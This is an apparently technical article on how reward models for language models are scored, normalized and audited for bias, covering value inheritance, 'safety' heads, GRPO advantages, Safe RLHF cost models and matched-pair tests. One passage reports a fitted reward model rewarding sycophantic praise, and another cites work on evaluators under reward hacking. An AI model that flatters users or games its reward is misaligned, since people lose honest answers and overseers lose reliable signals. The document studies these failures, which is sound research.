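The ten public models also differ in their training data and methods, so the team trained its own. It started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and training settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training moved the models closer together, raising agency words such as "choice" and lowering "neighbors" and "volunteers" in the Gemma-based model, while raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy" in the Llama-based one.

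The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it. Two other results suggest that this number doesn't apply to all reward models. A reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve features of the original language model.

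Since both reward models learned from the same data in the same way, the remaining difference must come from the language models they started from. Those models differ in size and vocabulary as well as pretraining, but the team found the same contrast in their own probabilities. This is good evidence that reward models inherit some of their rankings. Calling the rankings "values" requires a further assumption, because the psychologists validated their lists on texts written by people. A high rank for "freedom" as a one-word answer need not mean that a reward model gives higher scores to advice that favours personal freedom in, say, a family dispute.

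### From the reward model to the policy

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* states that the biases lead to meaningful differences in the behaviour of language models trained with these reward models. Its evidence is the list of highest-scoring tokens rather than the behaviour of such language models. In the earlier study, Christian and colleagues called the effect on trained policies unclear.

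High scores are a better place to look for harm, because training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Very low scores barely matter for answers the policy would almost never give anyway. Suppose a policy answers the "greatest thing" question with "homosexuals" one time in a billion, and the reward model scores that answer 14 points below the usual ones. With a β of 1, the formula for the best policy makes the answer about a million times less likely, but no user would notice the change.

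A much smaller gap can matter on another question. Suppose a user asks whom the Nazi regime persecuted, and half of the policy's answers mention gay people. If the reward model scores those answers one point lower than the others and β is 0.5, their share falls from 50% to 12%. To find out whether such a gap exists, a researcher has to score realistic answers to that question, because the score of −11.31 is not evidence of one.

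Bias in a reward model can reach a policy, as Gaebler, Isley and colleagues showed in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) for gender stereotypes. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They took preference labels and, in steps, switched a larger share of those that went against the stereotype. They then trained ordinary reward models on the labels, used those models to pick the best responses from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned language models on the selected responses.

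The more labels the researchers switched, the more often the resulting policies recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which were not part of the training. The results were similar for three language models with 12 to 20 billion parameters.

This is the best support for the fifth premise, but it concerns gaps between plausible answers to the same prompt, not the lowest scores in a vocabulary. The researchers also selected responses once from a fixed pool. They leave open what would happen in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score.

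A reward model's general quality does not settle the question either. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) discusses reports that a reward model's results can fail to correlate with the performance of policies trained with it. Christian and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models gave their lowest probabilities to foreign word fragments and code, rather than to the identity terms and taboo words that some of the reward models had scored lowest. This does not test the fifth premise directly, because Google did not use these reward models for training, but it shows that a language model's least likely answers can be very different from a reward model's lowest-scoring ones.

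### Harmful answers with positive scores

The opposite mistake is to treat a positive score as approval. Suppose a user asks how to get into a former partner's email account. In this constructed example, a reward model scores three responses:

| Response | Score | Score with an offset of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| A refusal that explains why and suggests a legal alternative | 5.3 | 1.3 |
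| A one-word refusal | 1.0 | −3.0 |

The instructions have a positive score, but the reward model predicts that people would prefer the helpful refusal 96% of the time. The offset makes the instructions' score negative without changing that prediction, so the sign of the score isn't evidence of approval or disapproval.

The one-word refusal scores below the instructions for breaking into an email account, but the reward model may just be penalizing curt answers. Somebody who tested only that refusal would conclude that the model favours breaking into email accounts. If the instructions also scored above a well-written refusal, that would be evidence of a real preference for the harmful answer.

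Even a reward model that ranks the responses correctly can reinforce harmful behaviour. If a policy never refuses, and a developer fine-tunes it on its own highest-scoring responses, the training example for this request will be a set of instructions, even though a good refusal would have scored higher.

### Heads labelled "safety"

Some reward models return several scores with names such as "helpfulness" or "safety", which seem to distinguish harmful answers from merely bad ones. Each score comes from its own small output layer, called a head. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, which has 19 heads, and describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

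Each head learned by regression to predict one kind of rating. The safety head, for instance, predicts the safety labels in the BeaverTails dataset. A separate small network takes the prompt as input and sets each head's weight in the final score. Most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of them.

A head's name does not show how it affects the final score. In the model's online documentation, Wang and colleagues work through a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest weight is "code-complexity", at 0.20, although the request has nothing to do with code. The verbosity head has a weight of −0.11, so a higher verbosity score lowers the final score.

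One audit checked whether ArmoRM's heads predict human judgments. For each head, it measured how often the response in a pair that people judged better got the higher score. It used two datasets, the first of which contained general preferences, with some pairs judged by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The second was HelpSteer2, where people rated each response separately for five qualities. The audit also built pairs from HelpSteer2 whose ratings differed by at least two points in one quality and by at most one point in each of the others.

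| Head | General preferences | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

All five heads do poorly in the first column, but even a head that works perfectly can do poorly there. People may have preferred the shorter response in most of those pairs, in which case a perfect verbosity head would be "right" less than half the time. Similarly, the less harmful response is often a refusal, which a good helpfulness head should score lower. The last column better tests whether a head measures what its name suggests. It strongly supports the verbosity head, but the figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs, and the other three heads are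 only moderately accurate.

The safety head's accuracy varied even more. It was 52% on the general preferences, 95% on pairs about refusing offensive requests, and 50% on pairs with deceptively worded instructions. However, the audit also reports on heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which are in ArmoRM's official list, so its safety figures may belong to a different head. The five names in the table do match the official ones.

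The heads also overlap. On the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the head that the audit calls "safety" was right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the helpfulness head. A low score from a safety head could therefore mean that a response is unhelpful. To use the score as evidence of harm, a developer needs to check the head on pairs that differ in harmfulness but are otherwise similar.

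Some qualities can't be judged from a single response. If an assistant praises a user's poem, the praise may be sincere or sycophantic. To test for sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues removed the user's stated opinion from the prompt, generated new responses and checked whether the assessment changed. They used the result as one of 89 named criteria in a reward model that adds up weighted scores. They fitted the weights to a language model's rankings of responses.

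The language models had ranked the responses under principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. A single score would have hidden this problem. The researchers replaced the positive weight with a penalty and trained new policies. The stronger the penalty, the less a policy's rating of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it.

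## Normalization: giving scores a zero and a unit

To call a score low or a response unsafe, a developer has to decide where zero lies and how large one point is. A normalization is a rule that sets one or both. Some normalizations adjust scores after the model produces them, and others change how the model is trained.

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a request for a lentil soup recipe and three to a question about a tenancy agreement. Its scores for human-written answers to many other prompts average 1.0. Its scores for a few reference responses average 2.5 on the soup prompt and −2.6 on the tenancy prompt. The table shows what six normalizations do to the six raw scores.

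| Answer | Raw score | Global constant | Centred on references | Divided by spread | Z-score | Percentile | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.63 | 100 | −0.08 |
| Soup B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 80 | −0.47 |
| Soup C | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.22 | 0.20 | 60 | −1.70 |
| Tenancy A | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.6 | 1.22 | −0.88 | 40 | −0.44 |
| Tenancy B | −2.1 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.91 | 20 | −0.47 |
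| Tenancy C | −2.2 | −3.2 | 0.4 | −1.22 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.51 |

### One rule for the whole pool

The mildest normalization subtracts the same constant b from every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − b.

Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues chose b for InstructGPT so that zero was the mean score of the contractors' own example answers. This shift keeps all differences between scores the same, but it also leaves the prompt offsets in place. Soup C gets exactly zero in the table, but that doesn't show that it is as good as a recipe a contractor would have written.

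A z-score also divides by the standard deviation s of a pool of scores, after subtracting the pool's mean m:

z = (r − m) / s.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used this rule to keep the scale consistent when the team retrained the reward model. Its pool was the original language model's responses to the task's prompts. Zero is the pool's average score, and one unit is the pool's standard deviation. The gap between two normalized scores no longer converts directly into a preference probability, but multiplying it by s recovers the original gap, which does.

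Z-scores keep the prompt offsets too. Suppose another reward model gives the same soup scores but adds 5 to every tenancy score. Both models predict the same preferences between answers to the same prompt. But Tenancy A's z-score rises from −0.88 to 0.04, and Soup C's falls from 0.20 to −1.69 even though its raw score stays at 1.0.

In the same example, z-scoring gives both models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but their units still differ. Both models predict that people would prefer Soup A to Soup B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.71 in the first model's z-scores and 1.73 in the second's. The first model's gap is smaller because the distance between its scores on the two prompts inflates its raw standard deviation. Averaging the two sets of z-scores would therefore give the second model more than twice as much weight in comparing the soups.

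Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that rescaling each judge's scores with one mean and one divisor across all prompts does not remove that judge's offset for each prompt. In a group of reward models and language-model judges, these offsets then look like disagreement about the responses.

A percentile is the share of the other responses in the pool that score lower, so zero means the lowest score in the pool. Applying the same increasing transformation to every score in the pool leaves percentiles unchanged. Percentiles discard the size of the gaps between scores, so Soup A's 2-point lead over Soup B and Tenancy A's 0.1-point lead over Tenancy B both become 20 percentile points. They still depend on prompt offsets, since adding 5 to the tenancy scores would lower Soup C from 60 to 0.

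Ranking the answers to each prompt separately also removes the offsets, but then the best answer to every prompt looks equally good. Afrin and Shihab also warn against adding up ranks from several judges, since a one-rank difference may be large for one judge and trivial for another. They recommend using labelled examples to learn how each judge's scores map onto a common scale.

### Centring on reference responses

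To remove the offset of each prompt, a developer can subtract the mean score of reference responses to the same prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/m) Σ_j r(x, y_j),

where y_1 to y_m are the references. Any constant added to all scores for the prompt cancels. Zero means that the reward model scores a response the same as the average reference, so it depends on who or what wrote the references. Soup B and Tenancy B both get 0.5, which makes them equally far above their references but not necessarily equally good.

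Centring removes any information about quality in the prompt's mean score, and this loss made the selected responses worse in the Poolwise tests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, using half of the prompts to choose the fraction. For five of the six core models, the best fraction was always zero.

In reinforcement learning, centring is safer because the offset does not change the ideal policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt to bring their mean close to zero, which helps keep training stable across prompts.

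### Dividing by the spread within a prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the policy write several responses to each prompt. It then computes an advantage for each response,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s_r,

where r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. As *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. The rule therefore removes both the offset and the scale, separately for every prompt. Zero means the average of this particular group.

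This normalization removes the difference between a large score gap and a trivial one. In the table, the soup and tenancy answers get identical advantages. Yet the raw scores, read as log-odds, predict that people would prefer Soup A to Soup C 98% of the time, but Tenancy A to Tenancy C only 55% of the time.

With two responses, normalization preserves only which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is 10 points or 0.001.

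A response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group even when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one, but 0.38 if seven are correct.

Fractional rewards make the problem worse. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward for each item depends on how many people named it. When only one recommendation in a group succeeds, an item that 1 of 40 people named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. In one run with this scaling, training became unstable after about 850 steps. However, the paper calls this a worst case. Training worked once the researchers also controlled output length, and with a 2-billion-parameter model the scaling improved results.

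Bradley-Terry reward models produce fractional, noisy scores. If several responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread among their scores is noise, and dividing by that spread makes the noise as large as a real difference on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives this analysis and tests it by leaving out the division. The resulting policy won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks and produced more varied responses. With exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference.

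### A log-sigmoid around a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing the score with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference, and u is its logarithm. The reference itself gets log 0.5, or −0.69. Zero is a limit that a response could reach only if people were certain to prefer it.

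Subtracting the reference score before applying the log-sigmoid is essential. Because the log-sigmoid is curved, adding the same constant to every raw score, which is otherwise harmless, would change the gaps between the transformed scores. Applied directly to the raw scores, the log-sigmoid would shrink the gap between Soup A and Soup B from 2 to 0.04. If all the soup scores were 5 points lower, the gap would be 1.43. With the reference subtracted, it is 0.40 in both cases.

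The transformation is designed to compress differences among responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores with a beta of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by about 10. Training on u multiplies them by 1.01. This protects against optimizing for differences the reward model probably can't judge, but it also discards any that are real. The transformation also assumes the scale of the scores is accurate, so an overconfident reward model would make responses look "good enough" too easily.

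Adding transformed scores can also rank responses differently from adding raw ones. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw totals are equal. But if the two judgments are independent, the first response beats the reference on both with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45, so the first has the higher sum of transformed scores.

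For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning and used the 85th percentile of their scores. With both goals combined, the transformed rewards gave better policies than raw rewards at every penalty strength, as judged by a separate evaluator model. However, the helpfulness reference is relative to the model's own responses, so on a prompt that the model handles badly, a response at the 85th percentile may still be poor.

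### Penalties that pull scores towards zero

Other normalizations become part of the reward model's training. The penalty that Hong and colleagues introduced to limit overfitting adds the square of the batch's average score to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)².

The weight λ sets the penalty's strength. If the six answers in the table formed a batch, their average score would be 0.45 and the square of that average 0.20. Subtracting 0.45 from every score would reduce the penalty to zero, but the average soup score would still be 5.1 points above the average tenancy score. The penalty therefore fixes roughly one constant for the whole dataset and does not constrain the differences between prompts.

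The paper's explanation of how the penalty restrains extreme scores relies on a gradient proportional to each response's own score. A penalty on the average of the squared scores would have that gradient, but the penalty in the formula above pushes all scores in a batch equally and would allow scores of 100 and −100 in the same batch. The reported benefits don't depend on this explanation because they are experimental results. For example, a policy trained with the penalized reward model wrote 40% shorter responses on AlpacaEval 2 and had a higher win rate.

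A penalty on each pair goes further. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested the penalty

λ · (r_preferred + r_rejected)²,

averaged over the pairs. It pulls the midpoint of every pair to zero. A pair scored 5 and 1 would move towards 2 and −2, and a pair scored −2.0 and −2.2 towards 0.1 and −0.1. This removes the prompt offset but teaches the network that two excellent answers have the same average score as two terrible ones. The developers left the penalty out of their final recipe.

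*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), on training a chatbot, describes a loss term that penalizes the square of each score, which amounts to assuming that the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. The team added it because the scores fluctuated widely during training. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero and shrinks the gap between them, so it changes the unit as well as the zero.

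One alternative that Hong and colleagues tested adds −log σ(r_preferred) − log σ(−r_rejected) to the loss, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected ones below it. This makes the sign look meaningful, but it reflects only which response was preferred, so the less harmful of two harmful answers would get a positive score. Hong and colleagues expected this method to generalize worse than ordinary training.

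### Why "acceptable" needs outside labels

The three tenancy answers in the table could have the same raw scores and preference pairs whether all three were excellent legal advice or all three were wrong, so their quality can't be determined from those data alone. Z-scoring any pool with varying scores puts some responses above zero, even if every response is unacceptable.

Using more reward models doesn't solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of a group of judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives confident answers one point too many, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Only a source outside the group can separate the two explanations, and that source's own errors look like errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside sources that work differently, such as a program that checks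 answers and another judge.

Ratings of single responses are the most direct outside labels, because the regression loss (r − h)², where r is the score and h is the human rating, puts the scores on the raters' scale. If people rated all three tenancy answers 4 out of 4, training would raise their scores from about −2 to about 4.

Ratings can miss small differences, though. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences for pairs of responses that already had ratings from 0 to 4. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

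Regression nevertheless did well in their comparison, which used the same prompts and responses for both kinds of training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave the best accuracy, 94.1%. But the second stage depends only on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't keep the scores on the 0-to-4 scale.

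Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also rated how much better the preferred response was, from "slightly" (1) to "much" (3). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) develops a method for learning from such labels. These labels constrain the size of the gap between the two responses' scores as well as its sign, which helps to fix the unit but leaves each prompt's zero free. They can also change how to read a gap. One loss in HelpSteer2-Preference subtracts the label m from the gap, giving −log σ(gap − m). A "much better" pair with a gap of 3 then has a loss of 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss when the two scores are equal.

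### Ordered levels

Ordinal regression uses levels such as "bad", "normal" and "good" without assuming that the steps between them are equal. In a common version,

P(level above k) = σ(f(x, y) − t_k),

where f is the model's score and the thresholds t_k are the same for all prompts. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt changes the predicted levels, so the labels fix the offset. Each threshold has a clear meaning, since a response exactly at t_k has a 50% chance of being above level k. Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression for WILDREWARD because it does not treat the steps between users' levels of satisfaction as equal.

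*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the probability-weighted average rating as the score. In the first version, training on preferences alone pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. A second version adds labels that place bad responses at 1 to 3, normal ones at 4 to 6 and good ones at 7 to 9.

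The researchers tested both versions on 100 responses that experts had chosen as good and 100 they had chosen as bad. Even without the labels, good responses generally scored above 5 and bad ones below 5, possibly because the language model had already learned what such ratings usually mean. The labels moved most scores into the intended ranges, and the expected calibration error for the three levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. However, this was an easy test because the responses were clearly good or clearly bad. An AI system produced most of the general-purpose labels, with simple manual corrections, and the researchers suspect that errors in these labels explain uneven results on other benchmarks.

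### Scores whose sign means harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a "cost model" whose zero is meant to separate safe from unsafe responses. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses by harmfulness. For a pair in which y_1 is the more harmful response, the loss is

−log σ(C(y_1) − C(y_2)) − log σ(s_1 · C(y_1)) − log σ(s_2 · C(y_2)),

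where C is the cost and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1.5 and a harmless one has a cost of −0.5. The loss is 0.80. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total loss to 1.86, because the harmless response now has a positive cost. Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless and has a cost of zero. Since every prompt has such a response, the labels give all prompts the same zero.

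The first cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero. The next two rounds used new prompts, some written to provoke harmful answers, and the retrained models put 84.5% and 85.9% of responses on the correct side. Ranking accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% throughout.

The chance that a response with a positive cost is harmful also depends on how common harmful responses are. After the third round, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the policy's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. If a cost model correctly classified 85.9% of the harmful responses and 85.9% of the harmless ones, only about 13% of the responses with positive costs would be harmful. Even a zero based on labels therefore needs to be rechecked when the prompts or the policy change, as the fixed cut-offs in the Poolwise tests did.

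Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the ranking term can overwhelm the labels. For k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels, so a safe response could end up above zero just because the other responses were even safer. Suppose the least safe of five safe responses has a cost of 0 and the others each have a cost of −1. Its four comparisons push its cost up with a combined strength of 1.08, while its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5.

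This argument assumes that each label counts once. The loss printed in *Safe RLHF* includes both labels again for every pair, so the response's label would push its score down four times, with a combined strength of 2. The objection therefore holds for some cost models but not for that formula.

Their examples of sensitivity to keywords are more troubling. The cost model marked as unsafe a response that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. As an alternative, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on safety labels alone, and it matched human judgments about 92% of the time on their own test set. They labelled any response with potentially dangerous information unsafe, whatever the user's intention, so their standard for "safe" differs from the one in *Safe RLHF*.

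Later work sometimes keeps zero as the boundary between safe and harmful responses. The plots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), for example, mark responses with costs above zero as harmful. Zero has this meaning only if the cost model was trained on safety labels. A cost model trained only on which of two responses is more harmful has an arbitrary zero, like any other preference model.

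An average cost below zero is even weaker evidence of safety. If nine responses have costs of −2 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −1, so the set meets a limit of zero on average cost even though one response is harmful.

### Colour scales

A heatmap normalizes its numbers too. The midpoint of the colour scale acts as a zero and its range sets the unit. The table shows one row of score changes, from the invented answer about raw chicken, drawn in three ways. Numbers below the midpoint are red and numbers above it are green. Each percentage gives the strength of the colour.

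| Token | Score change | Midpoint 0, range −2 to 2 | Midpoint 0, range −10 to 10 | Lowest to highest number in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.4 | red, 20% | red, 4% | red, 100% |
| "is" | +0.3 | green, 15% | green, 3% | red, 42% |
| "not" | +2.0 | green, 100% | green, 20% | green, 100% |
| "safe" | +0.6 | green, 30% | green, 6% | red, 17% |

The first version highlights "not". The whole answer looks almost white in the second, whose range might come from a large dataset with a few extreme values. The third makes "It" as vivid as "not". It also turns "is" and "safe" red, although both words raised the score, because its midpoint is 0.8, halfway between the lowest and highest numbers.

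Stretching the colours to fit each text has the same effect as dividing by the spread within a prompt. If the four numbers were a hundred times smaller, the third version would look the same. A reader could then mistake differences of a few thousandths of a point for strong preferences. Moving the midpoint is especially harmful on a map of log-probability ratios, where zero already means that both models give the token the same probability.

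A caption must state what the numbers measure, which model or models produced them, what values the midpoint and two ends of the scale stand for, whether the scale is the same for every text, and what happens to numbers outside it. For the first version, this caption would be enough: "Change in the reward model's score when each token is added, in points. White is 0, full red is −2 or lower and full green is +2 or higher, for all texts. The end marker (+1.1) is not shown."

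## Comparisons that do not depend on the zero or the unit

A researcher can avoid choosing a zero or a unit by asking a question whose answer depends on neither. Five designs do this.

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two responses to one prompt | The model scores this response above that one | Whether either response is good |
| Matched pairs that differ in one feature, over many prompts | This feature raises or lowers the score on average | Whether people would agree |
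| Difference of gaps across two framings, such as two versions of a question | The feature matters more in one framing than in the other | Which framing the model gets right |
| Share of prompts on which one kind of response wins | The model usually favors this kind | How large the gaps are |
| Ranks of the same responses under several models | One model places this response higher than another does | How far apart the scores are |

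A new unit changes the size of a gap but not its sign, so the first three designs support claims about direction.

### A worked study of group bias

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model penalizes responses that mention Muslims. A quick approach is to compare the mean scores of existing responses. In an invented example, four responses that use a Muslim family as an illustration average −2.5, and four that use a Christian family average 2.5. The 5-point gap looks like a penalty for mentioning Muslims, but it could also come from the type of question, since the first four responses answer legal questions and the other four answer everyday ones.

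*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) uses a definition with the same weakness. It calls a reward model fair if it gives all social groups about the same average score, even though each group has its own prompts.

A second reward model could add 8 points to every score for the four legal prompts and fit any set of preference pairs equally well. Its averages would be 5.5 and 2.5, so the same method would give a bonus of 3 points for mentioning Muslims.

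To remove the offsets, the researcher writes two versions of each response, one with the word "Muslim" and one with "Christian" but otherwise identical, and scores both under the original prompt.

| Prompt | "Muslim" | "Christian" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa rules | −3.1 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Unfair dismissal | −2.4 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| School admissions | −2.2 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Tenancy deposit | −2.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
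| Birthday menu | 2.8 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Packing for a trip | 1.9 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Choosing a pet | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Planting a garden | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

The mean gap is −0.15, and the "Muslim" version scores higher on three of the eight prompts. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error is 0.26/√8 = 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.06. The 5-point penalty has disappeared, and the remaining gap is compatible with a small penalty or none. If 200 prompts gave the same mean and spread, the interval would be −0.19 to −0.11, which would be good evidence of a small penalty. A gap of 0.15 corresponds to a predicted preference of 54%.

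The researcher has to compute the interval using prompts, not pairs, as the independent observations. Ten pairs written for the same prompt would probably resemble one another, so the researcher should first average their gaps into one number for each prompt.

This design would miss a penalty that applies equally to both words. Adding a third version with only "a family" could reveal one, but that version is also a word shorter, so the difference in length could affect its score.

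### When the prompt names the group

Sometimes the user mentions the group, for example by writing "I am a woman" before a question. Each version of the prompt then has its own offset, so scoring the same answer under both does not remove the offsets. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, faced this problem when they trained a policy to give equally good answers to different groups.

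They solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. They take the answers the policy wrote for a man, use fixed rules to change words such as "he" to "she", and score them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. They then do the reverse under the man's prompt. Any remaining gap in scores comes from differences between the answers or from side effects of changing the words.

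A difference of gaps also works across two prompts. For responses a and b and prompts x and x′, it is

D = [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] − [r(x′, a) − r(x′, b)].

The offset of x cancels in the first bracket and the offset of x′ in the second.

This helps interpret another result from Demir and colleagues. They found that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher under prompts that named a man or a white person, and that this advantage was larger for responses the policy had written for those prompts. Offsets could entirely explain the first finding but not the second, because they cancel in a difference of gaps.

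*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tests reward models that score images, using both positive and negative prompts. The images compared for each prompt differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. The models preferred images of White people even for negative prompts such as "dishonest".

### Comparing two models

Subtracting one score gap from another is meaningful only when both gaps come from the same reward model, because each model has its own unit. *One Bias After Another* reports that the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 was 10.68 points for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen and 2.81 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their accuracies were much closer, at 85% and 80%.

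Suppose mentioning a group lowers the score by 0.6 points in the Skywork model and by 0.3 in the other. The first penalty is twice as large in raw points, but it is 6% of the Skywork model's average gap on the benchmark, while the second is 11% of the other model's. Dividing by the average gap puts the models on a common scale, but the result depends on which pairs the researcher averages over. A model that often orders those pairs wrongly will also have a small average gap, which makes its penalties look large.

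A researcher who compares ranks does not have to choose a scale. If both models score the same 20 responses to a prompt, the researcher can compare where each model ranks the response that mentions the group. The 54-question study of inherited values used ranks this way. Ranks, percentiles and counts of wins all discard the size of the gaps between scores.

### Identity statements before an answer

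In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used matched pairs to test for racial and gender bias. They put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same answer and recorded which version the reward model scored higher. An unbiased model should score each version higher about half the time.

The most detailed test used a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit. The model preferred an answer with the statement "I am a woman." to the same answer with "I am a man." in 90% of cases, and preferred "I am black." to "I am white." in 79%. It also preferred both gender versions to the answer with no statement, the "woman" version in 99% of cases and the "man" version in 93%.

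The last two figures show that the model gave higher scores when almost any personal statement was included, perhaps because people on the forum often begin with one. Comparing a statement with no statement therefore mixes the effect of identity with the effects of style and length. Comparing "woman" with "man" isolates gender better. The study's summary figure for gender averages the size of the deviation from 50% over all three comparisons, two of which are against no statement, so it overstates how much of the effect comes from gender.

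A second test gives a rough idea of how large the preference is. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time. When the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell by 9 points. With the statements swapped, it rose by 6 points. The preference for "woman" was therefore very consistent, but usually too small to outweigh other differences between the answers. On a human resources forum, starting the better answer with the less preferred statement reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

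The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on the Reddit datasets came to prefer "woman" to "man", even though the language models they were built on had started with different preferences. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers preferred no statement at all, and tended to prefer "white" to "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

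Adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen statements and the original preference label, reduced the effect. This trains the model to ignore the statements, and it barely affected accuracy on ordinary pairs. The method assumes that the statements would not change people's preferences, which may be wrong when the writer's identity is relevant to the question.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

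*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, four of them recent. To test the effect of length, the researchers paired incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, about 170 words on average. They then replaced the correct solutions with longer versions of about 480 words. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Longer correct solution |
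|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

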